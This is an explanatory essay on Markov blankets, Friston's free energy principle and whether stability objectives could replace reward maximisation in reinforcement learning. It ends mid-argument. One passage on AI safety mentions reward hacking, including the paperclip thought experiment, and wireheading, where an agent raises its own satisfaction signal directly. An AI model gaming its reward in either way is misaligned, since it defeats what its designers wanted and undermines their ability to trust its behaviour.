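# Markov blankets as the boundary of an agent, and stability objectives as an alternative to reward maximisation

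## What a Markov blanket is, and what it would mean to replace reward

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates one part of a system from the rest. Someone who knows the values of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 in work on how programs can reason with probabilities, where he used it to identify which variables a calculation can ignore. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied the idea much more broadly. His free energy principle uses the blanket to mark the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings, and describes the living thing as keeping its condition within a characteristic range.

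Artificial intelligence standardly defines an agent differently, as a system that chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. A designer sets the boundary between agent and world in advance. Friston's account challenges both the goal and this way of setting the boundary. Assessing that challenge requires a little probability theory and reinforcement learning.

### Conditional independence

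Two variables are independent when knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Conditional independence is the same relation with a third variable already known. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, write it as an equation: X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for every value z that can occur,

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

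The usual phrase is that Z *screens off* X from Y.

In a simple example, E (for "external") is a fair coin. B (for "blanket") copies E with probability 0.9 and otherwise shows the opposite face. I (for "internal") copies B in the same way, with independent errors. I matches E when both copies are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82% of the time, so E is informative about I. But if B shows heads, I shows heads with probability 0.9 whether E was heads or tails. Once B is known, E gives no further information about I.

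B screens off I from E even though E has a strong effect on I in this chain, because all of that effect passes through B. The relation is also symmetric, so once B is known, observing I adds no information about E, and observing E adds none about I.

Real systems rarely screen perfectly, and conditional mutual information measures by how much they miss:

CMI(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) · ln ( P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) · P(y | z)) )

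The sum runs over all combinations of values, and its unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. A fair coin flip carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the chain, E and I share 0.22 nats when B is unknown and exactly zero when B is known. If a leak makes I bypass B and take its value directly from E one time in ten, the information they share when B is known rises from zero to about 0.004 nats. This is a tiny amount, but B is no longer an exact blanket, so someone has to decide whether it is good enough.

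### Pearl's blanket

Pearl uses a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which nodes stand for variables, arrows stand for direct influence, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it, and its *children* are the nodes its arrows point to. Pearl and colleagues show that a node's parents, its children, and its children's other parents, or *co-parents*, together always form a Markov blanket for that node.

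Co-parents belong in that list, even though no arrow joins them to the node, because of colliders, which are variables that two others influence. If X and Y are two fair coin tosses and M records whether they match, knowing X alone doesn't help predict Y, but knowing both X and M determines Y. Learning M raises the information the two coins share from zero to 0.69 nats. Knowing a collider therefore creates a connection between the variables that influence it, whereas knowing the middle of a chain cuts the connection between its ends. So M, the only child of X, cannot be a blanket for X by itself, and Y has to be included too. A search that checked variables one at a time would find neither M nor Y, because each on its own gives no information about X, though together they determine it.

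*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives a less abstract example, adapted from Pearl. A burglar or the neighbour's cat may cause movement, which sets off a house alarm. A power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear the alarm, although John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there is nothing to hear. The blanket of John's call consists of the alarm and his tinnitus. Once those are known, burglar, cat and surge make no difference to the odds that he phones. The blanket of "movement" has four members: burglar and cat (parents), alarm (child) and power surge (co-parent). The surge is included because, once the alarm has gone off, learning of a surge makes movement a less likely explanation. Conditioning on John's call instead of the alarm would also make surge and movement dependent, though more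 weakly, because the call is a consequence of the alarm, which is a collider.

Pearl's general definition is looser than this recipe. As *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) restates it, a blanket of X is any set Z of other variables such that, given Z, X is independent of all the remaining variables. A minimal blanket, from which no variable can be removed, is called a *Markov boundary*, though many authors now reserve "blanket" for the minimal set, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) does. Under the looser definition, everything in the world apart from X is trivially a blanket for X, because no variables remain for X to be independent of. For anyone who wants to use blankets to find agents, the bare claim that a cell or a robot "has a Markov blanket" is therefore uninformative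 until someone specifies which variables form the blanket and which lie outside it.

*Dynamic Feature Acquisition with Arbitrary Conditional Flows* (2020) proves that a variable lies outside the minimal blanket of X exactly when its conditional mutual information with X, given all the other variables, is zero. This provides a test for membership. In the proof, parents and children depend on X directly, and a co-parent depends on X because the shared child is among the known variables. The proof assumes that every arrow in the graph produces a statistical dependence, which can fail if two influences cancel.

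Two further limits matter when Markov blankets are applied to organisms. First, a blanket belongs to a model, and the modeller chooses the variables. Adding the state of John's phone battery to the alarm network expands his blanket from two members to three, even though John has not changed. Second, organisms have loops. Senses affect the inside, the inside affects movement, movement affects the world and the world affects the senses. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the diagram they reproduce from Friston's work is therefore not one of Pearl's graphs. The rule about parents, children and co-parents does not carry over automatically to such a system, so someone has to check the independence directly.

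### The agent that reinforcement learning assumes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and a new state. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook (2018) illustrates this with an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) recharge. It earns one point for each can and loses three if its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it.

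The agent's aim is to make the *expected return* as large as possible, where the return from time t onwards is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

The designer decides where the agent in this loop ends and its environment begins. Sutton and Barto's rule of thumb is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors lie outside the agent, and so do a person's muscles and skeleton. The boundary can also depend on the designer's purpose. A driver's actions could be defined as pressing pedals, twitching muscles or choosing destinations, and the textbook leaves the reader to judge whether any of these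 definitions is the right one.

Sutton and Barto always count reward as external to the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They do this even for animals, whose reward signals presumably arise inside the body. This is a convention that not everyone follows. In Murphy's opening diagram, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal. When he later turns to the standard formalism, the reward comes from the environment instead.

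*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) treats this vagueness as a serious gap. It argues that the field is poorly equipped to study the boundary between agent and environment because it has an agreed mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent. A criterion that located the boundary from a system's statistics, without relying on a designer, would fill part of that gap.

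### Surprise and variational free energy

Friston's alternative to return starts from *surprise*, which here is a number and not a feeling:

surprise(o) = −ln P(o)

P(o) is the probability the agent's model gives the observation o. If the model gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, a warm reading has a surprise of about 0.1 nats and a cold one about 2.3. Low surprise is linked to stability because an agent that keeps its average surprise low under this model will spend most of its time warm. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) postulates that agents maintain homeostasis, the steady internal conditions a body needs, by staying in states that minimise surprise.

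Surprise is often impossible to compute, because P(o) is a sum over every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation. *Variational free energy* is a substitute that an agent can calculate:

F = Σ Q(h) · ln ( Q(h) / P(o, h) )

The sum runs over hidden states h, and Q(h) is the agent's current belief about them. F equals the surprise plus a penalty for the distance between Q and the belief that exact Bayesian reasoning would give. The penalty is never negative, so F is never below the surprise.

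The coin chain shows the two ways to lower F. Suppose an agent sees only I, which shows heads, and has to form a belief about E. Heads had a probability of one half, so the surprise is 0.69 nats. If the agent believes that E is equally likely to be heads or tails, F is 0.96. As the agent shifts towards the correct belief, 82% heads, F falls to 0.69, the level of the surprise. Improving beliefs in this way is perception. To lower F further, the agent has to act to get a different observation, one to which the model gives a higher probability, such as by walking indoors when the reading is cold. *Active inference* is the family of agent models in which perception and action both minimise a free energy. For planning ahead, these models also use expected free energy, which adds expected ambiguity to the predicted distance from preferred outcomes.

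The agent's behaviour can depend on where P comes from, even though the formula is the same. If the agent learns P from experience, unsurprising observations are familiar ones. If a designer writes P, unsurprising observations are the ones the designer wanted. A cold room then has high surprise because the designer didn't want it, regardless of what the agent knew about the weather.

### Three senses of "replace"

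A stability objective scores an agent by how well it keeps its own states within a characteristic or preferred range. The claim that such an objective could replace reward may be about how agents are described, how they are designed or how safe they are. Evidence for one version of the claim is not automatically evidence for another.

As a matter of description, a system that keeps itself stable may not differ in kind from one that maximises reward. The can-collecting robot keeps its battery from running flat, as any homeostatic creature would, but it does so for reward. A thermostat's goal can also be written as a reward, equal to minus the distance from 20 degrees. According to Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Abel and colleagues report that Bowling and co-workers (2023) have since established exactly when this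 holds. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about timing. A stability objective can therefore be expressed as reward unless it violates at least one of the five axioms, for instance by leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked.

Active inference differs formally from reward maximisation, but the two are closer than its advocates' slogans suggest. Sajid and colleagues concede that the contrast is "in one sense" false, since a reward function can be read as the logarithm of a preference and vice versa. They still see a difference in how the agents behave. A maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an agent that matches a preferred distribution visits each state in proportion to its probability. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) puts that difference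 in the terms of reinforcement learning. It shows that, for agents that respond to what they observe as they go, minimising expected free energy is a *convex* decision problem, one whose score can be a curved function of how often the agent visits each state. With ordinary reward, each visit to a state earns a fixed number of points, and the score is their sum.

To be useful in design, a stability objective has to produce capable behaviour. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that a robot could run perception, control and learning on a single free energy, with its preferences inside its model of the world, so its builders would not have to design a separate reward. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites a growing number of experiments in which active inference solves standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often about as well as classical algorithms. But Torresan,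 Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that in such environments researchers commonly take the benchmark's own reward signal and declare it the preferred observation. Where they do, a good score shows that active inference can use a reward, but is little evidence that it can manage without one. Designers also have to specify the preferences, and their choice affects what the agent does and learns. When Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri gave four agents in a grid world different preference distributions, the agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their world worked.

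In the third sense, which interests people who worry about AI safety, a stability objective is a safeguard. Reward maximisers are prone to *reward hacking*, in which the agent scores highly by doing something nobody wanted. Murphy illustrates it with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a machine that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because its reward counted only paperclips. Sajid and colleagues say that active inference bypasses the problem of badly specified rewards by replacing rewards with beliefs about preferred outcomes. This seems too optimistic, because a designer can misstate a preference as easily as a reward, and an agent that learns its preferences may learn the wrong ones. In their simulations, agents that learned their preferences could settle into a niche that looks like reward minimisation. A stability objective may also invite *wireheading*, in which the agent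 raises its satisfaction signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. Sutton and Barto's textbook convention deliberately puts reward beyond the agent's reach to exclude this risk, whereas an objective defined over the agent's own internal condition is much easier for the agent to manipulate.

Four lines of work concern the boundary. Friston simulated a soup of interacting particles and looked for a blanket in it. Others calculated when blankets exist in linear systems, measured how well the edge of a self-replicating chemical spot screens its interior, and tried to define boundaries for agents that move, following the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. Five more concern the objective. A model of a hungry animal that defines reward as a return to balance mainly concerns description. The active inference planner does too, but it also concerns design. Agents trained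 to minimise surprise are a direct test of design. An agent that can reset its own needs and a proposal to make AI safer by giving it bounded needs both raise the safeguard question.

Showing that Markov blankets mark the boundary of an agent would not show that a stability objective can replace reward maximisation, or vice versa. The three-coin chain has an exact Markov blanket, but nothing in it pursues a goal. The can-collecting robot protects its battery inside a boundary that its designers drew by hand, and nobody had to check whether that boundary is a Markov blanket.

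## Friston's simulated soup: the blanket as the boundary of a living thing

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) set out to show that a boundary can form on its own. He simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that push, pull and excite one another at close range, then looked for a group of particles with a Markov blanket around it. He also argues that anything with such a blanket will look as if it forms beliefs about its surroundings and acts to preserve itself. This claim is the core of the free energy principle, and Friston offers the soup as a proof of principle.

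### How the soup works

The soup contains 128 particles, which Friston calls subsystems and compares to large molecules. Each has a position and a velocity in two dimensions, plus three numbers that represent its electrochemical state. In an isolated particle, those three numbers would follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaos in which values swing back and forth without exactly repeating. Most particles run fast and a few run slowly.

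Particles affect each other electrochemically and mechanically. Each one responds electrochemically to the average condition of the particles within a distance of one unit. Particles repel each other strongly when very close, and those with matching electrochemical conditions also attract each other, but less strongly. Friction slows them down, and a pull towards the centre keeps the soup together. Friston also chose a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing others electrochemically, though they could still push their neighbours.

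He simulated 2,048 seconds, with random jolts throughout. The particles usually flew apart at first, fell back towards the centre and, after about 1,000 seconds, settled into a clump that kept moving. Under some parameter settings, violent collisions kept the soup from ever settling, and under others it stiffened into something like a crystal.

### Picking out the blanket

To find a boundary in the clump, Friston made a table of links, A, with a row and a column for each particle. An entry is 1 if one particle influenced the other at any moment in the last 256 seconds, and 0 otherwise. He then applied Pearl's rule about children, parents and co-parents to the whole table at once:

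B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA

The first term identifies a particle's children, the second its parents, and the third its co-parents. A positive entry in B therefore means that one particle is in the other's blanket.

Friston then used B's principal eigenvector to score each particle by how firmly it belongs to the most interconnected cluster. He labelled the eight highest scorers internal (μ) and the other particles linked to them in B the blanket. He called blanket particles sensory (s) if external particles influence them and active (a) otherwise. The blanket had 38 particles, which left 82 external particles (η).

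The result looks rather like a cell. The eight internal particles sit close together, surrounded by active particles that support an outer layer of sensory ones. The particles that Friston had silenced drifted to the edge of the soup, and none ended up inside in any run.

But the procedure would find an inside and a blanket in almost any table of links, and Friston chose the number eight himself; a different number would have moved the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues add that a ring of blanket particles is expected when forces are short-range and particles are densely packed. They also ask why the table includes only electrochemical links and not mechanical forces. Friston writes that both kinds of influence share one table, but this is not true of the silenced particles, which still push their neighbours despite having no outgoing links in the table.

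A more basic gap is that Friston inferred screening off from the missing links without measuring it. Pearl's rule does not guarantee screening off here, because the soup is full of loops.

### Tracking and lesions

If the inside holds something like beliefs about the outside, the internal particles should carry information about external events. Friston tested this on the final 512 seconds. He reduced the electrochemical activity of the internal particles to 32 main patterns, using readings up to 16 seconds before and after each moment, and looked for the combination of these patterns that best predicted the movement of each external particle. As a comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection between inside and outside but preserves the rhythm of each.

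Five of the 82 external particles scored higher than the best score in the reversed analysis. The best-predicted particle was the one farthest from the internal cluster. Friston puts the probability of getting five such scores by chance at 0.00052.

That figure is too low because it treats the best reversed score, which is the highest of 82 noisy scores, as a fixed threshold that chance would beat one time in 82. If inside and outside were unconnected, the 164 scores from the two analyses would fall in random order, and the top five would all come from the real analysis about 3% of the time. Even this calculation assumes that the particles' scores are independent, which is doubtful because the particles jostle each other. The soup therefore gives some evidence of tracking, but much weaker evidence than the paper reports.

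Tracking outside events also falls well short of having beliefs about them. Friston compares the tracking to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which fell into step because they hung from the same beam. Each clock's swing predicts the other's, but there is no need to suppose that either clock has beliefs about the other. He also asks whether the internal particles anticipate outside events or help to cause them, which the test cannot determine.

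In a last experiment, Friston "lesioned" chosen particles in the soup by stopping them from influencing their neighbours electrochemically, then ran the simulation for another 512 seconds. Without lesions, the cluster kept its shape. When he lesioned the active particles, the cluster expelled them and sensory particles moved into the interior. Lesioned sensory particles drifted away, and lesioned internal particles migrated out through the blanket. So the cluster's shape depends on electrochemical influence among its parts. This follows fairly directly from the rules of the simulation, since particles attract each other only when their electrochemical conditions match. Friston did not lesion an equal number of outside particles for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the blanket in particular matters.

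### The argument step by step

The general argument does not depend on the details of the soup. It runs as follows, in the notation of Friston's later papers.

1. *Steady state (assumed).* The system's states change under a mixture of regular forces and random noise. After long enough, the probability p of finding it in any given state stops changing. Friston also assumes ergodicity, which means that the share of time the system spends in a state equals that state's probability.

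2. *Partition (assumed).* The states divide into η, s, a and μ, with no direct influence between μ and η. External states affect sensory ones, which affect internal ones. Internal states affect active ones, which affect external ones. Friston's reason for expecting such a division is that short-range forces cannot connect distant things directly.

3. *Conditional independence (presented as a consequence, but in need of its own check).* The blanket, s and a together, screens off μ from η. As in the soup, the absence of direct influence between μ and η does not guarantee this.

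4. *A map from internal states to beliefs (an interpretation).* For each condition of the blanket, there is a correct probability distribution over what lies outside. Friston treats the internal states as the parameters of a distribution q(η), and argues that q will equal the correct one.

5. *Minimising free energy (derived, given the rest).* At steady state, the average motion of the system has the form (Γ + R) ∇ ln p, where Γ measures the strength of the noise and R adds a circulating motion. The system therefore tends to climb towards more probable states, though by a roundabout route, which Friston likens to a winding mountain path. Climbing ln p is the same as reducing surprise, −ln p. If q is exactly right, free energy equals surprise, so internal and active states appear to minimise free energy too.

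Critics later found mathematical errors in the derivation, but its conclusion would be modest even if every step held, because the fourth step requires very little. The chain of three coins shows this. When the blanket coin B shows heads, the external coin E and the internal coin I are each heads with probability 0.9. An observer could therefore map I's behaviour to the correct belief about E and say that it encodes that belief, even though the coins do nothing that deserves to be called inference.

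Free energy also adds no new prediction in the fifth step, because when q is exact, the equation of motion is the one the physicist already had. In 2013, Friston claimed only that systems "appear to" minimise free energy, and wrote that the resulting homeostasis is "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

This limits what the argument can contribute to a debate about reward. The states that the system seems to prefer are the ones it occupies most often, whatever put it there. If a can-collecting robot trained on reward settled into a steady routine and had a blanket, it would also count as minimising free energy under this argument. Read this way, the free energy principle is a second description of the robot and gives no reason to build it differently.

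### A modelling tool or a physical boundary?

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two different things. A *Pearl blanket* is the original statistical tool, a feature of a model, while a *Friston blanket* is a physical boundary between a system and its surroundings. In the soup simulation, Friston builds a network of links, finds a blanket in that network, and then colours the particles as if the blanket were already a physical part of the soup. Bruineberg and colleagues call this the reification fallacy, the mistake of treating something abstract as concrete.

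They trace the same slide in later work. Allen and Friston (2018) first write that an organism's boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, which a statistician could accept. A page later, they write that the organism's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) argue that every living system has a Markov blanket, and that smaller blankets can assemble into larger ones.

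The division of the blanket into senses and actions shows how much the physical reading has to add. Friston's 2013 rule classes blanket members influenced from outside as sensory and the rest as active. In the burglar alarm network, the blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The variables outside it (the neighbours' calls and John's tinnitus) influence none of these four, so the rule makes all four active states of the movement, including the burglar who caused it. The rule gives sensible answers only for systems that already have something like a body, with sensors on one side and effectors on the other. Bruineberg and colleagues make the related point, using a network of 20 variables, that someone has to label a variable as internal before there is a blanket to find, and that choosing a different variable gives a different blanket.

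Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that researchers must choose between two options. They can keep the purely statistical concept, which does not determine where organisms end, or they can add philosophical premises about what is real. If they add the premises, any conclusion about where organisms end rests on those premises rather than on the mathematics. Bruineberg and colleagues call the two programmes "inference with a model", in which a scientist uses a model to study a system, and "inference within a model", in which the system itself embodies the model.

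*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the critique with 35 commentaries. One argued that there are not two types of blanket. On this view, whether a blanket corresponds to a physical surface depends on the model that determines it, and the useful task is to say which models allow that reading. Another accepted that blankets do not dictate what exists and argued that this is not a problem. Both replies seem reasonable, but they concede most of what matters for locating an agent. If a blanket corresponds to a physical surface only under some models, then finding a blanket is not enough to show where the agent is.

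### Is the principle too narrow or too broad?

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) deny that the free energy principle is the general principle its supporters take it to be. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) summarises the "trick" as imposing a blanket on a system after the fact and then redescribing whatever the system does as inference. Since this works for any dynamics, it is hard to see what observation could count against it.

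Maxwell Ramstead, who works on the principle, replied in *One person's modus ponens* (2022). He accepts that the critics' argument is valid but says it rests on a false premise, roughly that some systems lack the blanket the principle requires. He argues that blankets can be "soft", meaning that they hold only approximately. Newer versions of the principle also drop the assumptions of steady state and ergodicity.

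In 2013, Friston said that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. The blanket therefore helped to distinguish living things from other things that persist. If soft blankets extend to flames, the principle becomes more general but no longer helps to make this distinction. Ramstead's reply thus helps against the charge that the principle covers too little, but makes it harder to answer the charge that it covers too much.

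Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, define a "thing" as something with a Markov blanket, and conclude that any thing at a steady state away from equilibrium can be construed as performing an elementary kind of Bayesian inference. In the soup, a blanket was supposed to emerge from short-range forces. Because this paper makes the blanket part of the definition, no discovery about a thing could show that it lacks one.

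### Where a mind ends

Some philosophers have used blankets to settle a dispute about where the mind ends. Jakob Hohwy, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote at length, holds that perception and thought happen inside the blanket, and that the mind can only infer what lies beyond it. This is a form of internalism, the view that a mind stops at an inner boundary. The opposing view is that tools such as a notebook or a blind person's cane can be part of a mind.

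Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), replies that a living agent's blanket marks a boundary that is neither unique nor stationary. Friston had already accepted in 2013 that the boundary is not unique. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of cells, which enclose those of nuclei. He suggested that the blanket whose states vary least might be the special one, but called the idea speculative.

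With so many candidate blankets, internalism becomes trivially true. If a mind is whatever lies inside the blanket, everything mental is inside by definition. Philosophers who disagree about whether the cane is part of the mind can each draw the blanket to fit their view, either around the cane or at the skin, so the blanket doesn't settle their disagreement.

### Stones have blankets too

A stone's surface separates its interior from the weather at least as well as a cell's membrane separates its interior from its surroundings. If having a blanket makes something an agent, then stones are agents. Choosing the least variable blanket would favour stones, because they hardly vary.

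Friston saw this difficulty in 2013, when he contrasted living things with "a petrified stone". He answered that organisms act on their environment and move through many different conditions while returning to a limited set of them. He and his colleagues later developed this into a classification of systems with blankets. It separates inert systems, such as stones, from systems that have active states. In some active systems, called "strange", the internal states have no direct access to the system's own actions and so have to infer them. Friston and his colleagues suggest that strange systems may be a good description of agents.

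This is a fair reply to the objection as stated, since it doesn't imply that a stone is an agent. But it relies on added conditions about how a system acts, and these now distinguish agents from other things, so a blanket is at most necessary for agency. The new conditions may also be too weak, since a thermostat acts on the room it measures. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) note in *A Matter of Time* that flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although a user sets the thermostat's standard and the cell maintains its own.

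### Organisms that never settle

Another objection concerns the assumption of a steady state, which is a fixed probability distribution over a fixed list of variables. Critics from the enactive tradition, which studies living things as systems that produce themselves, argue that an organism's history keeps changing how it is organised. A tadpole that becomes a frog gains lungs and legs, so both the variables needed to describe it and their values change.

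In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), Kathryn Nave criticises the idea that an organism survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. According to MIT Learn's 2026 summary of the book, she argues that living things are inherently unstable and not merely complex. On this view, stability is the wrong starting point for an account of living things.

The soup cannot answer this objection, because it has no metabolism. The same 128 particles last from beginning to end, and Friston's blanket is a list of some of them. A real cell breaks down its membrane molecules and makes new ones, so a list of molecules soon goes out of date. This is the very reason Friston gave for denying a blanket to the candle flame, except that the cell replaces its parts more slowly. (Andrew Critch's alternative definition of a boundary, meant for agents that move, faces a version of the same problem.)

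Friston replies that real systems are only "locally ergodic", meaning that they behave as if they had a steady state on the timescale of a body but not of evolution. This is plausible for human body temperature, which stays within a narrow band for decades, but much less so for a growing embryo or for what a person knows or wants. Ramstead points out that newer versions of the theory do without a steady state, which would avoid the objection altogether. But in the original argument, the steady state connected free energy to stability by supplying the characteristic range to which the system returns. Without it, the theory needs another explanation of why minimising free energy should keep anything stable.

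### Organisation first, blankets second

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose keeping Markov blankets but giving them a smaller role. They first identify a living system by its *organisational closure*, which means that it makes and repairs the things that keep it going, such as the enzymes that drive its reactions, while taking in matter and energy from outside. Only then do they give it a Bayesian description.

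Their reason is partly an objection from Nave. A cell produces and repairs its membrane, whereas a blanket is a statistical pattern defined relative to a model. The pattern cannot explain why the membrane exists or why it lasts while its molecules are replaced. An account that starts from the blanket therefore presupposes the organisation it was meant to identify.

The proposal also changes what counts as a blanket. López-Díaz and Gershenson give each variable a separate node for each moment, which unrolls the loops into a graph without cycles, so Pearl's rule applies again. They then look for blankets around component processes, such as a metabolic loop, and expect many partly overlapping blankets instead of a single one around the organism. The graph alone can't show whether a candidate matters, so a researcher also has to ask whether the process really measures and controls something,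 and whether its activity helps maintain the processes that maintain it.

By this standard, a stone fails because it repairs nothing, and a flame fails because it does not produce the constraints that sustain it. An ordinary thermostat also fails, because its makers supplied its sensor, switch and standard of success. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that current AI systems lack closure too, however skilled they are, but they leave open the possibility that future ones could have it. The proposal therefore does not identify the boundary of an AI agent from its statistics alone. It makes closure the test of a living system, and many artificial agents that people want to draw boundaries around do not maintain themselves. The measures for detecting closure are also preliminary, and the paper's examples, from slime moulds to nervous systems, are predictions of what those measures would show.

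Even under this proposal, once someone has identified a boundary on other grounds, they can measure how well it screens the inside from the outside. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* measures this for chemical spots that grow and divide, in a simulation whose rules are completely known.

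## Linear systems: calculating whether a blanket exists

Friston's simulated soup is too complicated to solve exactly, so he inferred its blanket from the absence of direct influences between some of its parts. Linear systems with Gaussian noise can be solved exactly, so a researcher can write down which variables influence which and calculate whether the supposed blanket separates inside from outside. Usually it does so only approximately, and much of the technical dispute about the free energy principle is over how much that matters.

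### The inverse-covariance test

In a linear system, each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables, plus random jolts. The matrix J holds the weights, so J_μb is the influence of b on μ. A stable system settles into a steady state with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If all the averages are zero, this distribution depends only on the covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each variable varies and how far each pair rises and falls together:

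p(x) ∝ exp(−½ xᵀHx), where H = Σ⁻¹

Take one external variable η, one internal variable μ and one blanket variable b. In the expanded exponent, only the term −H_ημ·η·μ contains both η and μ. If H_ημ is zero, then for any fixed b the formula is a function of η times a function of μ, so η and μ are conditionally independent. Otherwise they are dependent given b. The blanket condition therefore holds exactly when H_ημ, the internal-external entry of the inverse covariance matrix, is zero. In larger systems, every entry that pairs an internal variable with an external one has to be zero.

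The covariances follow from J through the Lyapunov equation:

JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0

Γ is the strength of the noise. In the equation, the spread added by the noise balances the change caused by the dynamics. A zero in J means that one variable has no direct influence on another, while a zero in H means that the remaining variables screen the two off from each other. Solving the equation and inverting the result does not generally turn a zero in J into a zero in H.

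### A chain of three variables

Suppose η influences b, b influences μ, and nothing runs back. Each variable decays at rate 1, each link has strength 1, and the noise has covariance 2I, meaning separate jolts of equal size with Γ = I:

dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = −b + η + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + b + noise

This system is small enough to solve by hand. Noise adds 2 to the variance of η per unit of time and decay removes twice the variance, so the variance settles at 1. The covariance of η and b gains 1 per unit of time because η pushes b, and loses twice its value to decay, so it settles at 0.5. The same method gives variances of 1.5 for b and 1.875 for μ, and covariances of 0.25 between η and μ and 0.875 between b and μ.

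Once b is known, the covariance of η and μ becomes

0.25 − (0.5 × 0.875) / 1.5 ≈ −0.042

The corresponding entry of H is 0.037. η and μ are not directly linked, and η influences μ only through b, yet b is not an exact blanket. The chain of three coins had the same arrows and an exact blanket, but each coin took its value only once. Here μ responds to b with a delay, so it depends on b's past values as well as its current one. For a given value of b, a high η has probably been pushing b up, so b was probably lower a moment ago. μ is still catching up from that lower value, which is why the remaining covariance between η and μ is negative.

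The mutual information between η and μ is about 0.017 nats when b is unknown and 0.0008 nats when b is known, so b blocks about 95% of it.

If the links instead run both ways, each with strength 0.5, J is symmetric. (At strength 1, the variables would amplify each other without limit.) When J is symmetric and the noise is equal, the Lyapunov equation gives H = −J, so a missing link in J is also a zero in H. Given the present value of b, μ and η are then exactly independent.

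### Present values and whole histories

Both results reverse for an observer who knows every value of b up to the present. In the one-way chain, b's history contains everything that η has contributed to μ. The only other influence on μ is its own noise, which is independent of η, so the history is an exact blanket even though the present value is not.

In the two-way system, η and μ both influence b, so b is a collider. Its movements show roughly the combined effect of η and μ. If b has been rising faster than usual and η is low, μ is probably high. The covariance between η and μ that remains after conditioning on b is about −0.051.

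| System | Covariance of η and μ given b now | Given b's history |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain, strength 1 | −0.042 | 0 |
| Two-way links, strength 0.5 | 0 | −0.051 |

This explains why Friston's scheme keeps sensory and active states apart. If the outside directly influences only s and the inside directly influences only a, no blanket variable is influenced by both. The histories of s and a then screen off μ from η, provided that the noise in different variables is independent. A single b that influenced both sides and was influenced by both would be a collider. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue more generally in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely a reason to expect independence given the present sensory and active states, but that it does hold given their history under mild assumptions.

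The original argument for the free energy principle uses the steady-state distribution over states at a single moment, so it depends on the version with present values. That is the version that fails in the one-way chain.

### Two conditions under one name

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) found that different papers on the principle use "Markov blanket" for two different conditions, neither of which implies the other. The *flow condition* says that η does not directly influence μ or a, and that μ does not directly influence η or s. The *density condition* says that, in the steady state, μ and η are independent given s and a.

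They prove this with systems of four variables. In one, every link that the flow condition allows has strength −2/3, and H_ημ is −0.14, so there is no blanket. In another, η and μ influence each other directly with a strength of about −0.08, but the different routes of influence between them cancel, so the blanket is exact. A perfect statistical boundary can therefore exist even when inside and outside influence each other directly.

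Biehl and colleagues then grant both conditions and check the rest of Friston's 2013 argument, where three steps fail.

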